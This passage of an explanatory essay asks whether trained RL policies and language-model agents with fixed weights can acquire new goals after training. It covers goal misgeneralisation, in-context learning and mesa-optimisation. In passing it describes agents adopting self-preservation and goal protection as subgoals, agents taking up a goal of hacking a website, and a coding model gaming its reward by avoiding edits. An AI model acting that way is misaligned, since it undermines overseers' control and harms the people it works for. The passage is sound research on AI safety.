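# Can a trained policy acquire new goals after training, when it receives no reward?

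## What a trained policy is, and what acquiring a goal could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to improve the language models behind coding assistants. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a board or a maze, is called its environment. Most agents learn only during a training period. Deployment is the period of use after training, when the scoring and adjusting usually stop.

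A deployed agent can encounter situations that its training did not contain, such as a maze with the prize in an unusual place, another player with different habits, or an instruction nobody foresaw. In response, it sometimes appears to pursue a goal that nobody trained it to have. Whether it has acquired a new goal depends on which parts of the agent can still change and on what "goal" means.

### How training produces a policy

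A policy is the learned function that turns what an agent has observed into a choice of action. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* writes it as $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, which means that at step $t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ from the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ assigns in state $s_t$. $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. In practice the agent rarely sees the full state, so it works from an observation of it, such as the pixels on a screen.

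Training runs in a loop. The agent plays a batch of episodes, each a complete game or attempt. A reward function gives every step a number $r_t$, and the sum of these numbers over an episode is the return, often with later rewards discounted: $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly, making actions that led to high returns more probable and those that led to low returns less probable. The agent plays again with the new weights, and so on, often for millions of steps.

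The maze experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) show how little this loop specifies about an agent's goal. The agent earns +1 for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 on every other step. It wanders at first, but episodes in which it happens to reach the cross quickly score better, so the moves in them become more likely. By the end of training, it heads for the cross in mazes it has never seen. The algorithm keeps whatever weights produce high-scoring moves, without ever writing "reach the red cross" into the network. When the red cross was the only object in the maze, weights that steer towards anything red, or towards any cross, would have scored just as well.

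Accounts of reinforcement learning differ on whether the agent receives the reward. OpenAI's tutorial describes an agent that "perceives a reward signal" and has the goal of maximising it. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, objects that in the ordinary set-up the model never receives the reward, which is a number that the training algorithm uses, from outside the model, to decide which way to adjust the weights. Ringer compares this to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do. The descendants will sit on command even though none of the dogs was ever given a biscuit for sitting.

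As a reader points out in a comment under the essay, engineers can use the reward signal only to adjust the agent's weights, or they can also include it among the agent's observations. If the agent never observed reward, switching it off after training doesn't change the agent's observations, and the agent behaves as before. If it did observe reward, the signal could in principle continue to guide its behaviour with the weights fixed.

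A policy that could in principle use information in its input to change course may not do so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order drawn at random for each episode. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent's observations included its own past reward. The expert was then replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent kept following the new bot even as negative rewards accumulated in its observations. The agent's input contained everything it needed to notice the mistake, but its policy did not use that information to change course.

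### What can still change in deployment

The slightly fuller formula $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$ separates three things that can vary while an agent is in use. The observation $o_t$ changes at every step. The memory $m_t$ is whatever carries information from one step to the next while the weights stay fixed. It can be the internal activity of a recurrent network (one that feeds part of its own output back into itself), the text in a language model's context window, or notes in a file. The weights $\theta$ change only if somebody runs more training.

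A model can hold the same information in memory or in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares the two. In one condition, the researchers train a model on a fact and then ask about it with no reminder, so any effect must come from the changed weights. In the other, they leave the original model unchanged and put the fact in the prompt with the question. A right answer looks the same in both conditions, but the second model has the fact only while the prompt contains it. A goal held in memory would likewise last only while it remained there.

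Memory alone can change behaviour a good deal. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave language-model agents 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer. After each conversation, the agents could write a short when-then rule to an external store, which they could search in later attempts. When given corrections after failures, the model Claude Sonnet 5 raised its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7% with no change to its weights. Each of the two models tested also beat its own baseline when it used the store the other had built, so part of what the agents had learned was held outside the networks.

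This experiment provides limited evidence about goals, for two reasons. The rules came from feedback, which the agents in question here do not get. Its agents also had the same job throughout, settling the customer's request, while their knowledge of how to do it improved. New behaviour in deployment is therefore weak evidence of a new goal, even when the change is large and lasting.

Deployed models usually have fixed weights, but some companies update them often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. Cursor does something similar with an autocomplete model, and calls this unusual because most providers release a new model only every few months. Even at Cursor, each version's weights stay fixed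 while it serves users, and the learning happens between versions.

### Two notions of a goal

In the behavioural sense, an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as solving some task. Much of the later literature uses Shah and colleagues' definition, under which a model's behaviour in a setting is consistent with the goal of performing task X if the model performs X well there without further tuning. They add that the model needs neither an inner representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, the maze agent's behaviour in training is consistent with seeking red crosses, crosses in general, or red things in general.

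This generosity makes the notion easy to apply but also causes most of its problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes several awkward cases involving a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, no route is better than any other, so aimless wandering fits the goal of finding cheese as well as a determined search does. If there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse is after this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. This second problem affects whether a goal counts as new. If a mouse trained on cheddar runs to a piece of brie, an observer who had described its goal as "cheddar" will report a new goal, while one who had described it as "cheese" will report the old goal, even though both saw the same behavior.

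The internal notion of a goal is stricter because it requires a represented objective to cause the behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. The first estimates the current state from past observations and actions, the second predicts the next state after an action, and the third predicts how much reward a state yields. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many action sequences, uses the second part to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards predicted by the third, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals. If the third part has learned to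 recognise some kind of outcome reliably, that outcome is PlaNet's goal, and a researcher can identify where the program represents it.

Most trained policies have no such labelled part. They consist of a single network, so we have to investigate whether something inside it plays the same role. Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals and devised a test, which Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use to distinguish a goal from a habit. A rat learns to run to a spot in a maze where there is water, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, that is evidence of a goal, because the rat has combined what it was after with a new fact about the world. If it keeps running there, it has only a habit. The sphere-visiting agent that followed the wrong partner would do badly on such a test if its goal were to visit the spheres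 in the right order, but its behavior is consistent with a goal of following the partner.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue for using both behavioural and internal evidence, because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks skill, and so appear to lack the goal. It may also behave well only because doing so serves some other goal. Looking inside should help with both problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that it can settle the matter, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a separate classifier, given only the raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness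 objectively. The experiment only weakly supports this broad claim, since its networks sorted points into classes and had no outcomes to plan for. The warning about description still holds, though, so anyone who claims that a policy has a new goal should explain what the old one was.

### Four senses of "new goal"

People who say that a deployed agent has acquired a new goal may mean any of four things.

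In sense 1, a new setting reveals a disposition that training had already produced. Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on, and this one then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had already experienced stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake. The researchers call such cases goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new setting competently pursues an unintended goal that had earned good scores in training. The best-known example is an agent in the game CoinRun that ran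 to the end of the level even after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere. The agent has not changed in these cases, although its goal looks new to an observer. The new setting reveals which of several possible goals its training had produced.

Sense 2 covers objectives that the agent forms or identifies during play to serve something it already pursued. The agent may set itself a subgoal, an outcome it pursues because that outcome helps it reach another. Arghal and colleagues placed a language model in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the target. The model fetched the key first in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, which looks more like an old disposition than a subgoal. The agent may also work out from its observations which of several possible tasks is the current one, which is called goal inference. The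 sphere-visiting agent did this in training whenever it took the order of the spheres from its partner. The order could be new to the agent, but it had practised finding an order and following it.

Both of these senses are weak. Hardly anyone doubts that agents with fixed weights can acquire goals in either sense, and an agent that does so is still doing what its training prepared it to do.

The disputed case is sense 3, in which the agent adopts an objective that persists in its memory and was not among its training tasks. Clear published examples from games are hard to find, so this one is invented. Suppose an agent was trained only to collect apples and dodge monsters. In deployment it comes across another player piling up stones. It starts piling up stones too, and keeps doing so in level after level, long after the other player has gone. It passes up apples to do this, and when a wall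 blocks its way to the stones, it finds another route. Its weights have not changed, and clearing its memory makes it stop. This agent would have a new goal on the behavioural notion, and its finding new routes would be at least some evidence that it has one on the internal notion.

A sceptic could reply that if training had rewarded the agent for copying other players, then copying was its goal all along, stone-piling is only the latest thing it copied, and the case belongs under sense 2. The answer depends on how broadly one describes the training tasks. Many later objectives could count as new if the tasks are described as particular outcomes, but almost none may if they are described as general rules such as "do what the other player does".

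The same difficulty arises in the closest real-world case, which was not in a game. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents acquired the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face from another AI agent, not from a human. Hacking that site was presumably not one of their training tasks, but developers do train language models to carry out written requests.

Sense 4 is a change in the agent's final goals, the outcomes it pursues for their own sake, through a change in its weights. For example, in another grid game from Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stops learning earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. As its skill improved, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments and then earned almost nothing for a long time. With further training, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees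 remained. On the behavioural notion, its goal had changed from chopping as fast as possible to chopping sustainably, although the researchers did not look for a represented objective. Brown and Young also found that a second stage of training changed which objects their maze agents pursued, though some preferences from the first stage persisted.

Change of this kind needs continued training, so an agent with fixed weights and no reward cannot undergo it. A product that keeps learning from its users can at least begin to change this way. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding model at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the formula.

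## What fixed weights rule out and what they allow

Once training stops, nothing adjusts an agent's weights, so its final goals cannot change in the way that the tree-chopping agent's did. The stronger claim that the agent cannot acquire goals of any kind also assumes that goals come only from the weight changes made in training. If that were so, any goal that seems to appear later would have been there all along.

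### Reward as selection

The comparison of training to selective breeding in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* supports this view. If a model pursues a goal, Ringer argues, that is because training selected for pursuing it, and the goal will be something other than reward, which the model has never seen. (Whether some models come to aim at reward anyway is a separate, empirical question.)

Ringer at first thought the CoinRun agent's goal had changed in deployment, from getting the coin to moving right. Ringer no longer found the result puzzling after thinking of reward as selection. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level in training, so reward had also selected for "always move to the right".

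Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about language models in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. A language model in use is a function $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Its weights $\theta$ are the same before and after it receives a response from its environment. Language models often do better at a task when the prompt includes a few examples, which is known as in-context learning. According to the paper, this changes what the model is conditioned on but not the model itself.

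This is correct, but less conclusive than it seems. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's predictions can become more accurate as its context fills up, which they call "predictive improvement driven by interaction". They argue that today's agents are not curious, because the agents don't choose actions for what they would learn from them, and they lose what they do learn when it drops out of the context. Even so, Amayuelas and colleagues credit one system, WorldLLM, with meeting all four of their requirements for curiosity within a given domain, without changing its weights. WorldLLM writes down hypotheses about how its environment works, revises them as it observes more, and uses its prediction errors to choose actions.

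Fixed weights imply fixed goals only if an agent's goals are held entirely in its weights. Whether they are depends on what else the policy can use when it chooses an action.

### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, which we can write as $\pi(a \mid o)$. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as treating observations as though they were complete states of the world. For such a policy with fixed weights,

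$$o_t = o_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid o_t) = \pi(a \mid o_{t'}) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If the agent sees the same thing at step 5 and at step 500, its action probabilities are the same both times. Another player could spend the steps in between showing it how to pile up stones, and the probabilities would still be the same. The agent retains nothing from its experience, so it cannot acquire a goal that way.

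Lacking memory is a serious handicap even for ordinary tasks. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. Without memory, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Choosing at random between several actions can help, because a robot that always makes the same choice tends to get stuck in loops. But the probabilities never change, so the robot still isn't learning.

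A memoryless agent can still look flexible. If a flag shows which door to open, the agent may go to the red door when it sees a red flag and to the blue door when it sees a blue one. It forgets the flag as soon as the flag is out of sight. An unfamiliar observation may also trigger behaviour that nobody saw in training, but the disposition was already in the weights.

The one exception is an agent that changes its surroundings and later reads the changes back. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the example of a cart that drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so the track between the two points looks the same in both directions, and a memoryless policy cannot pick the right direction there. Adding an external switch that the cart can set, clear and see solves the problem.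 The cart sets the switch at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left. The policy is still memoryless, since it maps a place and a switch position to an action, but the cart's action in the middle of the track now depends on where it has been.

Nobody has to supply a switch, because an agent can leave information in its surroundings that later affects what it does. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, placed simple agents in a 13-by-13 grid where they could see only the cells around them and earned a reward only for reaching a goal. In one version of the grid, each agent left a trail that gradually faded. Agents of almost every size earned more with the trail than without it, although they got no reward for leaving or following it. The evidence that the trail was replacing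 internal capacity was weaker and was statistically significant at only one of the sizes tested. The experiment shows that the surroundings can store useful information for an agent with no memory of its own. It doesn't show a fixed policy picking up a goal this way, because the agents' weights changed throughout as they learned.

The exception is consistent with the rule about identical observations, because a corridor with a mark on the wall is a different observation from the same corridor without one. If somebody wipes the mark away, the agent goes back to doing what it did before the mark was made.

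### Policies with memory

A policy with memory can use the whole history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, so we write it as $\pi(a \mid h)$. It can respond differently to two identical views if different things happened before them. In practice, a recurrent network keeps a summary of the history instead of the full record. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write such a network as

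$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}).$$

At every step, the function $f$ takes the latest input $x_{t-1}$ and the previous memory $m_{t-1}$, and produces an output $\pi_t$ and a new memory $m_t$. The weights determine $f$, which stays fixed, while the memory keeps changing.

A fixed function of this kind can carry out a learning procedure. Suppose the task is to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. The best estimate of the probability of heads is

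$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2},$$

where $n_H$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of heads and tails so far. The estimate is 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after three heads and one tail. The formula never changes, but someone who applies it learns about the coin, because the counts change.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict such tosses, without telling it to count anything. When they plotted its memory states, the pattern closely resembled the grid of possible counts. The way they trained it explains why. Each training sequence came from a new coin, and the network never learned directly which coin it was, so the only way to predict well across many coins was to use the tosses it had already seen. More generally, they show that a network trained to the optimum approximates

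$$\pi_t(x_t) \approx \sum_k P(k \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid k, x_{<t}),$$

where $k$ runs over the possible tasks (here, coins). The network averages the predictions that suit each task, and it gives more weight to the tasks that fit what it has seen.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this idea on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the mathematically optimal solutions. The bandit agents received their rewards as inputs, so the prediction tasks are more relevant here. There, the networks adapted to each new sequence with fixed weights and without receiving a score for their performance.

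### Two doors and no reward

The same mechanism can determine which goal an agent pursues. In an invented example, a building has a red door and a blue door. In each training episode, a fair coin flip, which the agent doesn't see, determines which door it should open. Lights in the corridor flash red or blue, and each flash independently has an 80% chance of matching the correct door. Opening the correct door earns a reward, which the training algorithm uses but the agent never observes. Suppose training produces a policy that weighs the evidence correctly and heads for a door once it is more than 90% confident that the door is correct.

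The engineers now fix the weights and switch off the reward. The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 in each task. A red flash raises its belief in "red door" to $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.80$, which isn't enough, so it waits. After a second red flash,

$$P(\text{red door} \mid \text{two red flashes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94,$$

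and the agent sets off for the red door. If the second flash had been blue, its belief would have gone back to 0.5. In general, the odds in favour of "red door" are $4^d$, where $d$ is the number of red flashes minus the number of blue ones, so $d$ is all that the agent needs to remember.

The agent keeps heading for the red door after the lights go out, because $d$ is still in its memory. If we reset $d$ to zero, it no longer favors either door. A memoryless agent would be right half the time if it had to choose with the lights off, and 80% of the time if it followed the flash in front of it.

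Kaelbling and colleagues worked out the best policy for a similar problem, in which one of two doors hides a tiger. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and what it hears indicates the correct side 85% of the time. It loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. The best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to reach five. The agent can follow a small fixed diagram instead of calculating probabilities. After each sound it moves to the next node and takes the action specified there. It never needs to observe its reward.

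Everything Ringer says about reward is true of the two-door agent. Reward selected its weights, but the agent never received it. Yet training did not determine which door the agent would pursue in any later episode. That depended on the flashes, which affected the agent's choice through its memory. The argument from fixed weights therefore fails if it is meant to cover an agent's current target, but it could still be right about the range of targets the agent can have.

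### A green door

Suppose the building has a third, green door, and the lights start flashing green. Going to the green door was never a training task. An agent that had learned exactly the calculation above would give that task a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so no number of green flashes could raise that probability. If green flashes are equally likely under both training tasks, the agent keeps assigning each a probability of 0.5 and goes on waiting. If the network happens to process green much as it does blue, the agent may walk to the blue door.

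The theory gives little guidance about which of these a real network would do. Ortega and colleagues assume in their derivation that the true task is one the agent was trained to consider. They note that a network's accuracy on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalises. The network might even walk to the green door, but a single case could be an accident of how it handles colour.

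Turnbull and Simon (2026) write in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the best solution to the training objective treats every new situation as one of the training tasks or a mixture of them. A perfectly trained model should therefore be unable to work out a task it was never trained on. But language models evidently can do this, which Turnbull and Simon describe as paradoxical.

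Researchers have studied the puzzle with a simple prediction problem. Each task is a hidden list of numbers, $\beta$. The model sees several inputs $x$ with outputs close to $\beta \cdot x$, and it has to predict the output for one more input. The best solution for the training tasks is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \beta_k \cdot x}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where the weight $w_k$ is larger the better training task $k$ fits the examples. A new task has no term in this sum, just as the green door had none in the agent's calculation. The alternative is to estimate $\beta$ directly from the examples, without relying on the list of training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising and generalising predictors.

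Which one a network learns depends on the diversity of its training tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and could not solve new tasks. Networks trained on many more tasks could solve new ones, even though this meant departing from the best solution for their training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found a similar transition using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks.

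More training can also reverse the effect. With an intermediate number of tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. Turnbull and Simon offer an explanation based on kernel regression, a simpler learning system that they could analyse mathematically. In that system, the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so the learner reaches the generalising solution first and loses it if training continues long enough. Their experiments suggest that this is at least partly true of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. If so, a model can handle unfamiliar tasks partly because its training stopped early.

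These results show that a network with fixed weights can perform a task that was not in its training. I don't think they show that it can acquire a new goal. Its job throughout is to predict the next output, and a new $\beta$ changes only which prediction is correct.

The equivalent for the door agent would be to train it with forty door colours instead of two. It might then learn to go to whichever door matches the flashes, and it would go to a green door when the flashes were green, even if green was not among the forty. Whether that counts as a new goal again depends on how broadly one describes the training tasks. It looks more like goal inference, because the agent is still choosing within a range that its training established, even though that range now includes colours it has never seen. The imagined agent that took up stone-piling would be a clearer case of gaining a goal, provided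 that no training had rewarded piling stones or copying.

Whether an objective is new depends on how much of it comes from the weights and how much from the history. The history supplies only a choice between two options for the two-door agent, but it would supply most of the content of the stone-piling agent's objective. A defender of the argument from fixed weights could reply that even the stone-piling objective would not be new. The weights fix how the agent responds to every possible history, including one in which it watches somebody pile up stones, so the disposition to start piling them was there from the beginning. This is true, but the same reasoning applies to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules that can run any program written on its tape. Its rules fix what it will do with every possible program, but it would be strange to say that it already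 contained a chess program before anybody wrote one.

### What this leaves open

The table applies this to the four senses of "new goal", for agents with fixed weights.

| Sense of "new goal" | No memory | No memory, but can mark its surroundings and read the marks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A new setting reveals an old disposition | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2. The agent forms a subgoal or infers the current task | Only if the current observation shows what is needed | Possible | Possible |
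| 3. The agent adopts a lasting objective that was not among its training tasks | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| 4. The agent's final goals change through its weights | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The bottom row is true almost by definition. The argument from fixed weights falls short in the third row, because it rules out a lasting new objective only for agents that have nowhere to keep one. Other agents could in principle acquire one, since a policy that depends on the whole history could respond to some histories by taking up stone-piling. But ordinary training gives us no particular reason to expect such a policy.

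How long such an objective lasted would depend on where the agent stored it. In the training procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe, the agent's memory returns to the same initial state at the start of every episode. If deployment works the same way, the agent loses anything it picked up in one episode before the next begins. A language-model agent that keeps notes in a file could retain an objective across episodes, as long as it rereads the file and nobody deletes it.

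## Arguments about objectives inside learned systems

A policy can store a new objective in memory, but this does not explain why a trained network would have objectives of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) offers the best-known explanation. It argues that training can produce a network that runs its own search for good actions, and that the objective guiding this search may differ from the training objective. The paper is mainly about safety, but people often cite it when a deployed agent seems to have developed its own goals.

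### The inner alignment argument

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through anything. Its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either. Training optimised them to make few errors, but they do no optimising themselves.

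Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that earn a high return. If the network it finds also searches, for instance by predicting where several plans would lead and choosing the best, then one optimiser has produced another. Hubinger and colleagues call the network in this case a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. It ranks plans by an internal objective, which they write as $O_{\text{mesa}}$, while training ranks networks by the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. If the network plans perfectly, the two are related as follows:

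$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

A network with weights $\theta$ behaves in whatever way is best by its internal objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, and training selects the weights whose behaviour is best by the training objective. Because training scores only behaviour and not $O_{\text{mesa}}$, any internal objective that leads to the same behaviour during training does equally well, as with the maze agent and its red cross.

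This can happen even when the training data would allow someone to tell the objectives apart. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that training rewards the agent when the lamp is lit. A network that tries to maximise button presses and a network that tries to maximise lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Someone who studied the timing of the rewards could work out that the reward depended on the lamp. But training selects networks by their behaviour, which is identical here. The two networks would behave differently only if, say, somebody disconnected the button from the lamp.

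Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training might favour a substitute over the intended objective because the substitute can be simpler to represent and can require less computation. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than simply disliking pain.

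The inner alignment problem is getting the internal objective to match the training objective. The outer alignment problem is getting the training objective to match what the designers want.

### Why diverse tasks might favour search

The argument so far does not show that training will produce learned optimisers. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that plays it does not need to search. Hubinger and colleagues think search becomes worthwhile when tasks vary widely. Training can correct a network only after it has acted, but a network that searches can work out a response to a new situation as it arises.

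They illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It faces $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimisation for itself in each situation, and it divides the rest of the budget among the $N$ policies. Each situation then receives a total of

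$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For example, suppose each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training to build. With ten kinds of situation, using those 50 bits directly on the policies would give each situation 5 bits, which is better than the 1 bit that search would provide. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the direct approach would give each only 0.05 bits, so search is far better.

Readers challenged these assumptions in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper. One pointed out that different tasks may not need different policies, since the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. Another objected to treating the effort of building a search as independent of the environment, because an efficient search needs built-in knowledge of its subject. Hubinger agreed that this effort would vary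 somewhat, but expected the amount of optimisation needed to vary more.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a system needs search to perform well. One critic argued that a large enough network with enough training could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks with heuristics alone, and noted that developers had built strong players of the video games Dota and StarCraft without the tree search used by the board-game program AlphaZero. Hubinger believed that AlphaZero without its tree search played at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. Another commenter invented a game in which a cryptographic function scrambles the position after every move, so that heuristics seem useless. The critic replied that this was not a realistic task.

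Diversity is therefore a reason to look for learned optimisers, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected them mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some game-playing networks. Ngo and colleagues also cite work from 2023 that found internal objectives, and a simple procedure for optimising them, in transformers trained to predict sequences.

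### New subgoals from a fixed objective

A learned optimiser's internal objective continues to guide its behaviour after training ends. Even if that objective stays the same because the weights are fixed, the optimiser can start pursuing new things.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose internal objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to vacuum the floor, so the robot cleans well and earns good scores. After deployment, it comes across a potted plant and finds that vacuuming up the soil is more effective. Emptying plant pots is a new subgoal that serves the same final goal, but to an owner who thought the robot wanted clean floors, it seems to have taken up a strange new goal.

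Some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues list acquiring resources, persuading others, and keeping one's present goals from being changed. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent that was never trained to protect itself might still do so if it could predict that being switched off would prevent it from fetching the coffee. It could work this out without a reward if it had a good enough model of the world and could plan with it.

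These are new goals in sense 2, and they should disappear once they stop being useful. If the soil became too wet to vacuum up, the robot should leave the plants alone.

### Objectives that depend on what the agent learns

New information can make an agent give up a subgoal as well as adopt one. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot's internal objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that it destroys the dirt it collects. If it discovers in deployment that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning, even though its objective has not changed.

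A policy's criterion for success could also change after training if its objective refers to something it has learned. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between building the content of the training objective into a network's internal objective and having the network learn that content as a fact about the world, which the internal objective can then "point to". A robot with "clean floors" built in would pursue clean floors whatever it learned about its trainers. A robot whose objective was "whatever my trainers want" would behave the same way at first if it believed that they wanted clean floors. If it then read a notice saying that the trainers now wanted silence above all, it would switch off its vacuum cleaner.

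Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment. They introduced it to describe how a network might become aligned during training, not as a theory of how goals change afterwards. Still, the information that the objective points to can keep changing after the weights are fixed. They note that such a network could look for parts of its objective in its environment on every run, so it would not need to store the whole objective in its weights. But the search takes time, and pointing to a model of the training objective is useful only once the network has such a model.

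The two-door agent works in much the same way, but it can choose between only two targets, whereas "whatever my trainers want" could refer to any outcome the agent can represent, including many that never came up in training. The agent would keep its new target as long as the relevant belief stayed in its memory.

The sceptic can reply, as with copying, that this is not a new goal in sense 3 because the agent's final goal is still to serve its trainers. I think this is right, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do. A false notice would redirect the robot as effectively as a true one if the robot believed it.

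### Inner learners

An agent can also pursue something without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objects to restricting the word "optimiser" to systems that search, and distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each, and output the best. A control process gets only one path through the world, and every decision along the way matters. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies.

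A thermostat is a controller that stores its target temperature. A more complicated controller with many sensors and responses might not represent its target in any one place, and Demski suggests that plants are like this. A guided missile could use a simple model of its target's movements and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. It would then have no goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, despite containing a model of the world and a represented objective. A chess program combines control and search, because it plays each real game only once but searches through many possible moves to do so. Demski is unsure whether control and search are two types of system or two ways of analysing systems.

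A network that learns in its memory, like the coin predictor, doesn't need to search either. This inner learner might also revise how much it values things, using a stand-in for reward that the network computes from its own observations.

Here is an invented example. An apple-collecting agent keeps a value $V$ in memory for each kind of object. Its stand-in for reward, $\hat{r}$, is 1 if its apple count has just gone up and 0 otherwise. Each time it touches an object, it updates that object's value:

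$$V \leftarrow V + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{r} - V).$$

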